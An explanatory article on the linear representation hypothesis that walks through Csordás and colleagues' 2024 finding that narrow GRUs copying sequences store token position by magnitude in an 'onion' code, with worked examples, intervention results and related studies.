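# Do very small neural networks learn nonlinear representations that larger ones do not?

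## Linear and nonlinear representations

A neural network turns its input into vectors, which are lists of numbers. To find out what the network has learned, researchers have to work out how those vectors carry information. Much current research starts from the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the claim that networks represent properties of their input as directions in the space of these vectors. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) reported an exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol, or token, at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks marked a token's position by a vector's size rather than its direction, while much wider ones kept a separate part of the space for each position.

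One experiment does not settle whether very small networks in general learn nonlinear representations that larger ones do not. The question is hard to answer partly because "linear" has at least three meanings in this literature. A representation can be linear in one sense but not in another, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing these senses.

### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

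The hidden state of a network is the vector of numbers it holds at one point in its computation. The width, N, is how many numbers that vector has. Suppose a network of width 4 has just read a short text and holds

h = (5, 3, −0.22, 0.97).

A feature is a property of the input that the hidden state carries: that the text is about a cat, say, or that its tone is happy, or which day of the week it names. No single entry of h need correspond to any of these. In an example adapted from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, let the cat feature have the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and the happy feature the direction (1, 1, 0, 0). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then contributes

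2 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 3 × (1, 1, 0, 0) = (5, 3, 0, 0).

Both features contribute to the 5 in the first entry. The last two entries encode the day of the week, here Wednesday, in a way explained below.

A direction is a fixed proportion among the entries, so all points along it lie on one line through zero. Combining one or more directions gives a subspace, which can be a line, a plane, or a flat region of higher dimension. The cat feature occupies a line, and the weekday occupies the plane formed by the third and fourth entries.

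"Very small" refers to N, the width of the hidden state. The networks with the magnitude code had hidden states of 48 or 64 numbers, compared with thousands in a large language model. But absolute width may not be the right measure. Csordás and colleagues point out that a language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a hidden state that is small by comparison, so it may also be under pressure to compress them. They did not test this possibility.

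### Encoding, decoding and dimension

In a linear encoding, the hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present, with each vector multiplied by the strength of its feature. The features "cat" and "happy" are encoded this way. Doubling the strength of "cat" doubles its contribution to the sum and leaves the contribution of "happy" unchanged.

For a failure, there is a scheme in an appendix to the paper that made the LRH popular, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It packs two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

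t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here Z is a whole number and the half-brackets mean "round down". With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the product Zx is 3.7, which rounds down to 3, and t is 0.352. The first decimal place of t holds a coarse version of x, and the later places hold y. Doubling x to 0.74 changes t to 0.752, so the part due to x goes from 0.3 to 0.7, where a linear code would give 0.6. Raising x from 0.37 to 0.39 doesn't change t, because Zx still rounds down to 3.

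A network cannot compute the sudden jumps in this formula exactly, but it can approximate them with steep ramps. Elhage and colleagues calculated that even a crude version, with Z as low as 3 and fairly wide ramps, reproduced random x and y with less error than keeping only one number or storing their average. Nonlinear packing can therefore help in theory, but they thought it unlikely that trained models use such schemes pervasively.

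Linear decoding recovers a feature's value from the hidden state. A linear map multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A feature is linearly decodable if such a map gives its value, with at most a threshold or a choice of the highest score at the end. The weights (1, −1, 0, 0) decode cat, since 5 − 3 = 2, and the weights (0, 1, 0, 0) decode happy, giving 3. The decoding weights for cat differ from the direction that encodes it. Using that direction as the weights would give 5, because the happy vector overlaps with it. As Garg and colleagues explain, the decoding weights for one feature have to be nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the vectors that encode the others. The encoding vectors may overlap with one another a good deal.

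The packed number can also be an example of linear encoding with nonlinear decoding, if we treat the first digit, 3, as the feature instead of x itself. Then t = 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.52, which is an ordinary weighted sum, so the encoding is linear. (Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.) But a linear map still can't recover y from t. As t rises from 0.399 to 0.401, y drops from 0.99 to 0.01 and then starts to climb again, and multiplying t by a fixed weight can't reproduce that drop. Recovering y requires finding the digit, subtracting its share of t, and then reading what is left. The narrow networks in the 2024 experiment pose a similar problem, because their hidden state is a sum of token vectors at different scales and only the largest can be read until it is removed.

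A variable can also be linearly decodable without being linearly encoded. For example, if a hidden state is (x, x²), linear decoding succeeds because the first entry is x. But the encoding is nonlinear, because doubling x from 1 to 2 changes the state from (1, 1) to (2, 4) rather than (2, 2). Neither property therefore guarantees the other, and Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding can require more dimensions than linear encoding alone.

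A separate property is whether a feature is one-dimensional, meaning that a single direction is enough to represent it and only its strength varies. The cat feature is one-dimensional, but the weekday feature is not, because the seven days are equally spaced around a circle in the plane of the last two entries: Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). On the third entry alone, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value. Projecting the days onto a slanted line would give all seven different values, but no line can keep every neighbouring pair equally close, including Sunday and Monday.

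The circle passes both of the other tests. Wednesday's vector adds to whatever cat and happy contribute. We can decode the day by multiplying the last two entries by each day's coordinates and adding the products. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the rest score less, so the highest score identifies the right day.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in two real language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Both models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around a circle. Their definition is meant to exclude features that only look multidimensional. Latitude and longitude, for instance, might fill a plane, but rotating the axes could split the plane into two statistically independent quantities, which would make them two one-dimensional features. They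 call a feature "irreducible" when no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They regard their circles as linear because each lies within a low-dimensional subspace, and as nonlinear only because that subspace is not a line.

### The hypothesis in its strong and weak forms

Elhage and colleagues state the LRH as the idea that features of the input correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. If feature i has the direction W_i and is present at strength x_i, the hidden state is

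x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

One empirical reason to believe that neural networks represent features as directions is the well-known finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Another reason is how networks compute. A typical layer applies a linear function and then a simple nonlinear one, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. Decoding a nonlinear representation would take more layers.

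That statement of the hypothesis combines the three properties described above. Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, later acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the wording conflated one-dimensionality with linearity in the mathematical sense, which he thought was much more important. He expected most interpretability work to need little change if features turn out to be circles or other shapes that still add and scale.

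Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, made a different distinction, between a strong and a weak LRH. The strong LRH is that networks represent all of their features as directions, and the weak LRH is that they represent some of their features this way. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding linear features, however many, doesn't show that a network has no other kind. A single genuine counterexample would refute the strong form but not the weak one, and Csordás and colleagues present their result as such a counterexample.

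### Superposition

A narrow network may have more features to store than it has dimensions, but it can still use a linear code by storing them along directions that are not orthogonal. This is called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

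Arranging five features as a pentagon in two dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a linear readout gives 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the two features on the far side, though all four should be 0. A threshold of 0.5 corrects these errors. But if two features are present and an absent one lies between them, the absent feature receives 0.31 from each and passes the threshold at 0.62, while the two present features read only 0.19 each and fall below it. The scheme therefore works well only for features that seldom occur together.

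Superposition in this form keeps the encoding linear, but the decoding may or may not be linear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore uses the term "linear superposition" only when a linear decoder can recover the feature almost exactly. For the small recurrent networks, superposition is the obvious alternative to a magnitude code, and a shortage of dimensions does not by itself explain why they did not learn it.

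### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

The question matters in practice because the usual tools for examining and controlling networks all assume some form of linearity. One such tool is the probe, a separate model that predicts a feature from the hidden state. To train a probe, researchers run many inputs through the network, record the hidden states, label each with the true value of the feature, and fit the probe to these pairs. A linear probe can use only a linear map, so it directly tests whether the feature can be decoded linearly.

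Whether a representation appears linear depends heavily on which feature the researcher probes for. The standard example is a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes of its hidden states told black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. A probe with a nonlinear layer did well, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. Then Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, trained linear probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, and accuracy reached 99 per cent. The network plays both sides, and it had encoded the board relative to the player whose turn it was. Elhage and colleagues published Nanda's account alongside their own paper as a case in which the linear representation hypothesis could well have been refuted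 but was not.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a network's hidden state as it runs, to strengthen or weaken a feature and so change the output. Strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, made the model write about the bridge. Steering relies on linear encoding, because adding the vector has to add the feature and nothing else. Superposition can prevent this even when the feature has a direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may also contain other features that happened to occur in those examples.

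Researchers use sparse autoencoders when they have no list of features to start from. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It scores every vector in the dictionary against the hidden state, sets most of the scores to zero, and adds the remaining vectors, each multiplied by its score. If the sum is close to the original state, researchers can look at which inputs give each vector a nonzero score and try to interpret it. By mid-2024, Anthropic had trained one that yielded 13 million features. Because the dictionary vectors add linearly and the scores come from a linear map with a simple cut-off, the method assumes both linear encoding and linear decoding, as Garg and colleagues observe.

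Much research now relies on these assumptions. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that many assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools. Csordás and colleagues worry about the consequences for safety work, which aims to find dangerous mechanisms before they do harm. A search that looks only for directions may miss anything a network stores in another way.

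### Reading a feature and showing that a network uses it

A successful probe shows that information about a feature is present in the hidden state, but not that the network uses it. If every later layer gave zero weight to the first two entries of the earlier invented state h = (5, 3, −0.22, 0.97), a probe would still read the cat feature perfectly, but the feature would have no influence on the output. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation from using it, and they complain that the literature often treats evidence for one as evidence for the other.

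To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers intervene by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as predicted. With the invented state, one could subtract 2 × (1, 0, 0, 0), which leaves (3, 3, −0.22, 0.97), and let the network continue. If the output becomes what it would have been for a text without the cat, the network was using that direction to represent cats. If the output doesn't change, the network probably wasn't using it, at least at that point in the computation. Engels and colleagues tested their circles this way. They altered the circular part of the hidden state in two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that the models use the circles to count forward in days and months.

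Csordás and colleagues also base their argument mainly on interventions. They edited the part of the hidden state thought to hold the token at one position, then checked whether the network repeated the sequence with only that token replaced.

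## The sequence-copying experiment with small recurrent networks

Csordás and colleagues presented their experiment in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language. They chose a task that fixes in advance what the network must store. The network reads a string of random symbols followed by a start marker, then must output the same symbols in the same order. It cannot look back at the string once it reaches the marker, so its hidden state must hold the symbol at each position.

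### The task and the networks

The researchers used an alphabet of 30 symbols. For each sequence they picked a random length from 1 to 9 and drew every token independently, so a symbol could occur more than once. They trained on one million sequences and tested on 5,000 others. About 20 trillion nine-token sequences are possible, so a network can't succeed by memorising its training set. (Only 930 sequences have one or two tokens, and nearly all of those must have occurred in training, so the test sequences are mostly longer.)

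The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs). A recurrent network starts with a hidden state of zeros and updates it once per token, using the same weights each time. In a GRU, learned gates control the update. If x_t is the vector for the token at step t, the new hidden state h_t comes from four equations:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)

u_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_h)

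h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

The matrices W and U and the vectors b are learned. The function σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector u_t is the new content the network could write, and r_t controls how much of the old state goes into that content.

The update gate z_t matters most here because it sets how much of the old state the network replaces with new content. Suppose one entry of the old state is 0.8 and the new content for it is −0.5. If the gate for that entry is 1 (fully open), the entry becomes −0.5. If the gate is 0 (closed), the entry stays at 0.8. A gate of 0.1 mixes the two, giving 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67.

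After the start marker, the network outputs one token per step. A linear map turns the hidden state into a score for each symbol, and the network outputs the highest-scoring symbol, which becomes its next input. The code that the narrow networks learned depends on this autoregressive feedback. Csordás and colleagues preferred GRUs to the more common long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) because a GRU has one state vector to edit instead of two.

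They trained networks of six widths, from 48 to 1,024, with five runs at each width. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps of 256 sequences, or about ten passes through the data. They counted a test sequence as correct only if the network reproduced every token. Average accuracy was 0.95 at width 48, 0.97 at width 64 and 1.00 at every larger width. The narrow networks therefore copied almost as well as the wide ones, but it remained to find out how they did it.

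### Testing for a subspace at each position

Based on the linear representation hypothesis, the researchers first expected the final hidden state to contain a separate subspace for each position. The token at each position would determine the values in its subspace.

They tested this by swapping parts of the hidden state between two inputs. Suppose the base input is "x d y c" and the source input is "b k a m". If positions 1 and 3 have their own subspaces, copying the contents of those subspaces from the source's hidden state into the base's should make the network output "b d a c", with "b" and "a" from the source and "d" and "c" from the base. Neither input contains the whole target sequence, so the network can produce it reliably only if the swap transfers the tokens in positions 1 and 3 and leaves the other two unchanged. In the experiment, each position had a 50 per cent chance of being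 swapped.

A subspace need not line up with individual entries of the hidden state. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with this difficulty. They illustrate it with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, p and q, are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. The network's hidden state is the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the sum of the state's two entries is more than 1.8.

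With p = 0 and q = 1 as the base, the hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94). With p = 1 and q = 1 as the source, it is (0.60, 1.28). Changing p from false to true in the base ought to change the answer to "true". But copying the first entry from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If we first undo the rotation, the two states become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first entry now gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28). These entries add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The variable p had its own direction in the hidden state, but that direction did not line up with either entry.

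The right rotation for a trained network isn't known in advance, so DAS learns it. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs after each swap match the intended ones as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the original version, the researcher had to choose how many rotated dimensions to give each variable. Wu, Geiger and colleagues made those sizes learnable in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) so that they could apply the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so trying every size is impractical.

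Csordás and colleagues also learned a separate assignment for each rotated dimension, either to one position or to none, so that they would not have to assume every position gets the same number of dimensions. A network might devote more dimensions to the first token, because every sequence has one but only the longest have a ninth. The unassigned dimensions could hold other information, such as the length of the sequence.

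Let R be the learned rotation, and let m be a vector with a 1 for each rotated dimension assigned to a chosen position and a 0 for every other dimension. The edited hidden state is

h_edited = Rᵀ (m ⊙ R h_source + (1 − m) ⊙ R h_base)

The method rotates both hidden states, takes the chosen dimensions from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back with Rᵀ. The network continues from the edited state. The swap counts as successful only if every output token is correct.

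The swap's accuracy was 0.00 at widths 48 and 64, 0.01 at width 128, 0.18 at width 256, 0.91 at width 512 and 1.00 at width 1,024. The two widest networks therefore have a separate subspace for each position. The paper's introduction also puts width 128 in this group, but the accuracy of 0.01 contradicts that.

### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

The networks might instead have stored pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the sequence "c a b e" these would be (c, a), (a, b) and (b, e). Feedback makes this code useful, because a network that has just output "a" can use the pair beginning with "a" to output "b" next.

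However, pairs can't be the whole solution. In "a b a c", the symbol "a" comes first before "b" and then before "c", so the pairs alone don't determine what to output after "a". About three quarters of random nine-token sequences contain a repeated symbol, and the networks copied these too. Csordás and colleagues accept that a network using pairs would need another mechanism as well.

To test for pairs, they used the same method but assigned the rotated dimensions to pairs instead of single positions. Replacing one token in the middle of a sequence meant replacing two pairs, the one ending with that token and the one beginning with it, so the source had to have the same neighbouring tokens as the base. They replaced only one token at a time, because replacing several would have copied over most of the hidden state and made the test too easy.

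Pair swaps had an accuracy of 0.01 at widths 48 and 64, 0.54 at width 128, 0.97 at width 256, and 1.00 at the two largest widths. Success at the two largest widths is no evidence that the networks stored pairs, since any network with a subspace for each position would also pass this test. The result is more informative at width 256, where swapping single positions had an accuracy of only 0.18. But part of that gap may be because the single-position test replaced about half the tokens at once, while the pair test replaced one.

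### Position as magnitude

Both subspace tests failed on the narrowest networks, so the researchers looked at the update gates. At width 1,024, the gates closed sharply and at different times. For example, the gates for one group of entries might stay open until the network had read the third token and then close, preserving the information stored there from that token. Gates for other groups closed earlier or later, so each position in the sequence had its own set of entries. The pattern was the same for every input.

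At width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together as the network read the sequence. Each new token changed the whole hidden state, but by less than the token before it, and no entry in the hidden state was reserved for a particular position.

A short calculation shows how gates like these could mark position by size. Suppose the new content u_t depends only on the current token, and the gates take the invented values 1, 0.29 and 0.10 for three successive tokens. The first token enters at full strength. The second update keeps 71 per cent of it and the third keeps 90 per cent of what is left, so it finishes at 0.64. The second token enters at 0.29 and finishes at 0.26, while the third enters at 0.10 and stays there. The final hidden state is

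0.64 u₁ + 0.26 u₂ + 0.10 u₃

and each token is about 0.4 times as large as the one before.

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. Tokens at all positions share the same directions, and a token's scale encodes its position. The output layer picks out the token with the largest scale. The network outputs that token, receives it back as input and subtracts it from the hidden state. This removes one layer of the onion, and the process repeats with the next largest token.

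They tested this idea with a different kind of intervention. To replace the token at position j, they added a vector to the hidden state:

h_edited = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

s_j = g γ^j + β j + b

Here E[new] and E[old] are vectors for the new and old tokens. The researchers learned them for the intervention instead of taking them from the network. The vector s_j sets the scale of each entry at position j. Its main part is the exponential term g γ^j, which shrinks at each step if γ is below 1, and the term β j + b allows a linear change. The vectors g, γ, β and b are also learned and are the same for all tokens and positions.

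This formula uses only the position, the old token and the new token. So for it to work, replacing "a" with "b" in position 4 must change the hidden state in nearly the same way whatever the other tokens are.

The table gives the accuracy of copying and of each intervention, averaged over five runs.

| Width | Copying | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
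| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last two columns give the best comparison, since both tests replaced one token at a time. At width 64, the onion intervention succeeded 87 per cent of the time and the pair intervention 1 per cent. Greater freedom to fit the data doesn't explain the difference. At that width, the onion intervention has 2,176 learned parameters, while the rotation for the position subspaces has 2,016 free parameters, not counting the assignment of dimensions.

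The researchers also tested whether the exponential term was necessary. When they fixed γ and β at 1, accuracy dropped from 87 to 21 per cent. With these values, the scale changes by the same amount at every step. The learned token vectors can still stretch or flip each entry, so the control allows almost any linear schedule but not an exponential one. The large drop is good evidence that the scale in these networks does not change linearly.

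The onion column is also high for the wide networks, even though they have a subspace for each position, so the intervention's success alone doesn't show that a network relies on magnitude. For widths 48 and 64, the argument that the networks do so also depends on the failure of both subspace interventions and the gradual closing of the gates.

### Storing and reading three tokens

To show that such a code can work, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with the scales fixed in advance. The hidden state starts at zero, and the model adds the first token's vector at scale 1, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. When output begins, the scale resets to −1 and shrinks in the same way, so the model subtracts each token's vector at the same scale at which it was added. The model learns only the token vectors and the output layer. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy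 on the copying task.

For a worked example, let there be three symbols with the vectors a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), and let the output layer choose the symbol whose entry is largest. The model reads "b a b":

1. After the first "b", the hidden state is (0, 1, 0).
2. Adding "a" at scale 0.4 gives (0.4, 1, 0).
3. Adding the second "b" at scale 0.16 gives (0.4, 1.16, 0).

Now the model has to output the sequence:

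1. The largest entry is 1.16, so it outputs "b". Subtracting "b" at scale 1 leaves (0.4, 0.16, 0).
2. The largest entry is now 0.4, so it outputs "a". Subtracting "a" at scale 0.4 leaves (0, 0.16, 0).
3. The only entry left is 0.16, so it outputs "b". Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 0).

The two copies of "b" share an entry, but this causes no problem because subtracting the first copy removes exactly 1 from that entry and leaves the second copy's 0.16.

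The method works only if the earliest remaining token always has the largest entry. The worst case is a token followed by many copies of some other symbol, since the copies pile up in one entry. With a decay of 0.4, that entry can reach at most

0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.67

which is still below 1. The same holds after each subtraction, because everything left in the hidden state is then a scaled-down version of the same problem. In general the decay should be below 0.5, the point at which the endless sum reaches 1. A decay of 0.6 would fail on the sequence "b a a a". The three copies of "a" would add up to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.18, which is more than the 1 for "b", and the model would output "a" first.

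A small decay keeps the tokens well separated but makes the late ones tiny. The ninth token enters at scale 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. In the 16-bit format called bf16, the numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so if an entry already holds 1, adding 0.0007 rounds back to 1. Subtracting the first token then leaves 0, and the ninth token is lost.

With one entry per symbol, as in the example above, this happens if the ninth token is the same symbol as the first. It also happens if the ninth matches the second, because bf16 numbers near 0.4 are about 0.002 apart. It doesn't happen if the ninth symbol is new to the sequence, since its entry still holds 0. In a trained network the token vectors generally overlap, so large and small contributions share entries much more often. Csordás and colleagues still found that their networks learned onion representations easily in bf16. They suggest that many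 entries may hold copies of the same information and together make up for each one's limited precision. It is unclear how many tokens a network could store this way.

The code also restricts the order in which a network can recall tokens. It is well suited to repeating a sequence forwards or backwards, but a network that needed only the fifth token could not read it directly, because the four larger ones would obscure it.

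### Why a linear map cannot read the code

The smallest case that shows the problem has two symbols and two positions. The following example is a derivation from the toy model's rule and does not appear in the paper. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), with scale 1 for the first position and 0.4 for the second. There are four possible sequences:

| Sequence | Hidden state | First token | Second token |
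|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (1.4, 0) | a | a |
| ab | (1, 0.4) | a | b |
| ba | (0.4, 1) | b | a |
| bb | (0, 1.4) | b | b |

The two entries always add up to 1.4, so the four points lie on one straight line, in the order the table lists them. The first token is "a" for the first two points and "b" for the last two, so a threshold halfway along the line is enough to tell them apart.

The second token alternates a, b, a, b along the line. A linear map gives each point a score that steadily rises, steadily falls or stays constant along the line. A threshold on that score can cut the line at most once, but separating the two values of the second token would take three cuts. The best possible linear readout therefore gets three of the four sequences right.

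Longer sequences make this worse. With three positions there are eight points on the line, and the third token alternates from each point to the next, so the best threshold is right for only five of the eight. By the ninth position the best threshold is right 50.2 per cent of the time, barely above chance. This example is only an illustration, since the trained networks had 30 symbols and many more dimensions. But a linear probe used to decode the whole sequence at once from the narrowest networks also failed almost completely.

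Once we subtract the first token's vector from the state, a linear map can read the second token perfectly. The states for "aa" and "ba" both become (0.4, 0), and those for "ab" and "bb" both become (0, 0.4). But the vector to subtract depends on the first token, so the procedure as a whole is nonlinear.

The same four points show why the onion intervention can succeed where swapping subspaces fails. Changing the second token from "a" to "b" always adds (−0.4, 0.4) to the hidden state. This takes (1.4, 0) to (1, 0.4) if the first token is "a", and (0.4, 1) to (0, 1.4) if it is "b". Adding this fixed vector therefore replaces the second token correctly whichever token comes first.

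If we take "ab" as the base and "ba" as the source, transferring only the second token should give "aa". The first entry minus the second is 0.6 for the base and −0.6 for the source. Whatever rotation we choose, swapping part of the state can only move this difference from 0.6 towards −0.6. But the difference has to be more than 1 for the model to output "a" twice, because the first entry must still be the larger one after the model subtracts the first "a". A method like DAS could not find a subspace for the second token here because there isn't one.

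If we treat "a in position 1" and "b in position 2" as features, this code encodes them linearly, but they can't be decoded linearly. The toy model also doesn't need to use magnitude in a case this small, because two entries could hold one token each. The example shows why the code is hard to read, but not why a network would learn it.

### How closely trained networks match the toy model

In the toy model, a token has the same direction at every position and only its length changes. Csordás and colleagues describe their trained networks in the same way, but their intervention doesn't test this strictly, because the scale s_j is a vector whose entries can shrink at different rates. For example, a token's vector could be (1, 1) at one position and (0.8, 0.2) at the next, which changes both its length and its direction.

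*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) measured these directions in another network, an LSTM of width 128. Co-author Yair Lakretz and others had earlier trained it to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, spelled as sequences of phonemes (individual speech sounds). The 2026 study isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the network's state just before it read the phoneme from its state just after. The contributions got smaller from the start of a word to its end, as the onion account predicts. They stayed the same size in untrained networks of the same design, so the shrinking came from training.

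However, the directions changed with position. A phoneme's contributions pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions but were close to orthogonal at distant ones. This could have been an effect of the surrounding phonemes, so Momeni and colleagues ran interventions. They compared the onion formula with a "spiral" formula, in which a phoneme's vector both shrinks and rotates by a steady angle from one position to the next. Neither formula included information about the surrounding phonemes.

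The onion formula succeeded 63 per cent of the time and the spiral formula 72 per cent when the edit was meant to turn a real word into a made-up one. For edits in the other direction, they succeeded 90 and 93 per cent of the time. The spiral formula did better mainly at late positions, where the onion formula's accuracy fell sharply. Swapping one subspace per position almost never worked, with success rates of 0 and 10 per cent, much as in the narrow GRUs.

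The exponential scale also mattered less here. In a separate comparison, a formula with only a linear scale reached 66 per cent, while the full onion formula reached 65 per cent. Words are only a few phonemes long, so a straight line may be a good enough approximation over that range. The LSTM also differs from the GRUs in its training data and design, and it is a single network of one width.

Momeni and colleagues therefore support the idea that positions can share a space and differ in scale, but not the stricter claim that a token's direction never changes. Csordás and colleagues did not report the angles between a token's vectors at different positions, so their narrow GRUs may rotate tokens too. If the rotation made the directions for different positions orthogonal, each position would have its own subspace, as in the widest GRUs. Magnitude codes and position subspaces might then be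 two ends of a range. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle grows as networks get wider.

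## Why the smallest networks used a nonlinear code

Width alone does not explain why the small networks learned nonlinear codes and the large ones learned linear codes. In a control experiment reported in the appendices to the 2024 paper, Csordás and colleagues trained a second set of networks without feeding their outputs back to them. At width 64 these networks still learned the task, and a linear map could recover most of what they stored.

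### Copying without feedback

In the control, the network received the same padding token at every output step, so it had to produce the whole sequence from its hidden state, without its earlier outputs as input. The task and the six widths stayed the same.

At width 64, the networks without feedback had an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.97 for those with feedback. The table shows linear probe scores for both sets of networks and scores for the three interventions on the networks without feedback, all averaged over five runs.

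| Width | Linear probe, with feedback | Linear probe, no feedback | Position swap, no feedback | Pair swap, no feedback | Onion edit, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

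In these experiments, the onion code appeared clearly only in networks that were narrow and also received their own outputs as feedback. At width 64, the linear probe scored 0.89 without feedback and 0.01 with it, so a narrow hidden state alone was not enough to produce the code. The networks of width 1,024 had feedback but still gave each position its own subspace.

The control also tests the method. Subspace swaps had failed on the narrow networks, and one might suspect that distributed alignment search simply doesn't work on so few dimensions. The pair swap's score of 0.95 at width 64 makes that unlikely. The reassurance is weaker for single positions, where the score was only 0.37 and varied a good deal between runs. At width 48 neither swap worked on any network, with or without feedback. (One appendix describes the pair swap as successful at every width, which doesn't fit its score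 of 0.18 at width 48.)

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks of width 64 without feedback store pairs of neighbouring tokens. This is a little odd, because they had proposed that pairs help a network look up what follows the token it has just received, and these networks receive no such token. The subspaces for neighbouring positions may instead overlap. A token would then transfer cleanly only if the source and the base had the same tokens next to it, which the pair test guarantees. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one a linear map can read most of the sequences.

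The width-48 network is harder to interpret. Without feedback, it was the only size that did not solve the task well, and none of the three interventions explains what it learned. A new recurrent decoder, trained on its hidden states, recovered 92 per cent of sequences when it received its own outputs and 77 per cent when it did not. So the hidden states held most of the information, but in a form that was hard to use without feedback. The linear probe scored 0.31 on this network and 0.01 on the network of the same width with feedback, which suggests that feedback made the code less linear here too. But the comparison is imperfect, because the network with feedback solved the task and the one without it partly failed.

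### Five probes at width 64

The researchers trained five kinds of probe on the final hidden state. A linear probe and a multilayer probe, which can compute nonlinear functions, each predict all the tokens at once. Two recurrent networks, one with feedback and one without, output one token per step. The fifth, the onion probe, identifies the most prominent token, subtracts that token's vector scaled for its position, and repeats.

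| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Recurrent, no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These scores seem to count a sequence as correct only if every token is right, since random guessing among 30 symbols would get more than 1 per cent of single tokens right. The linear probe could therefore score 0.01 on an onion code in which only the first token is easy to read.

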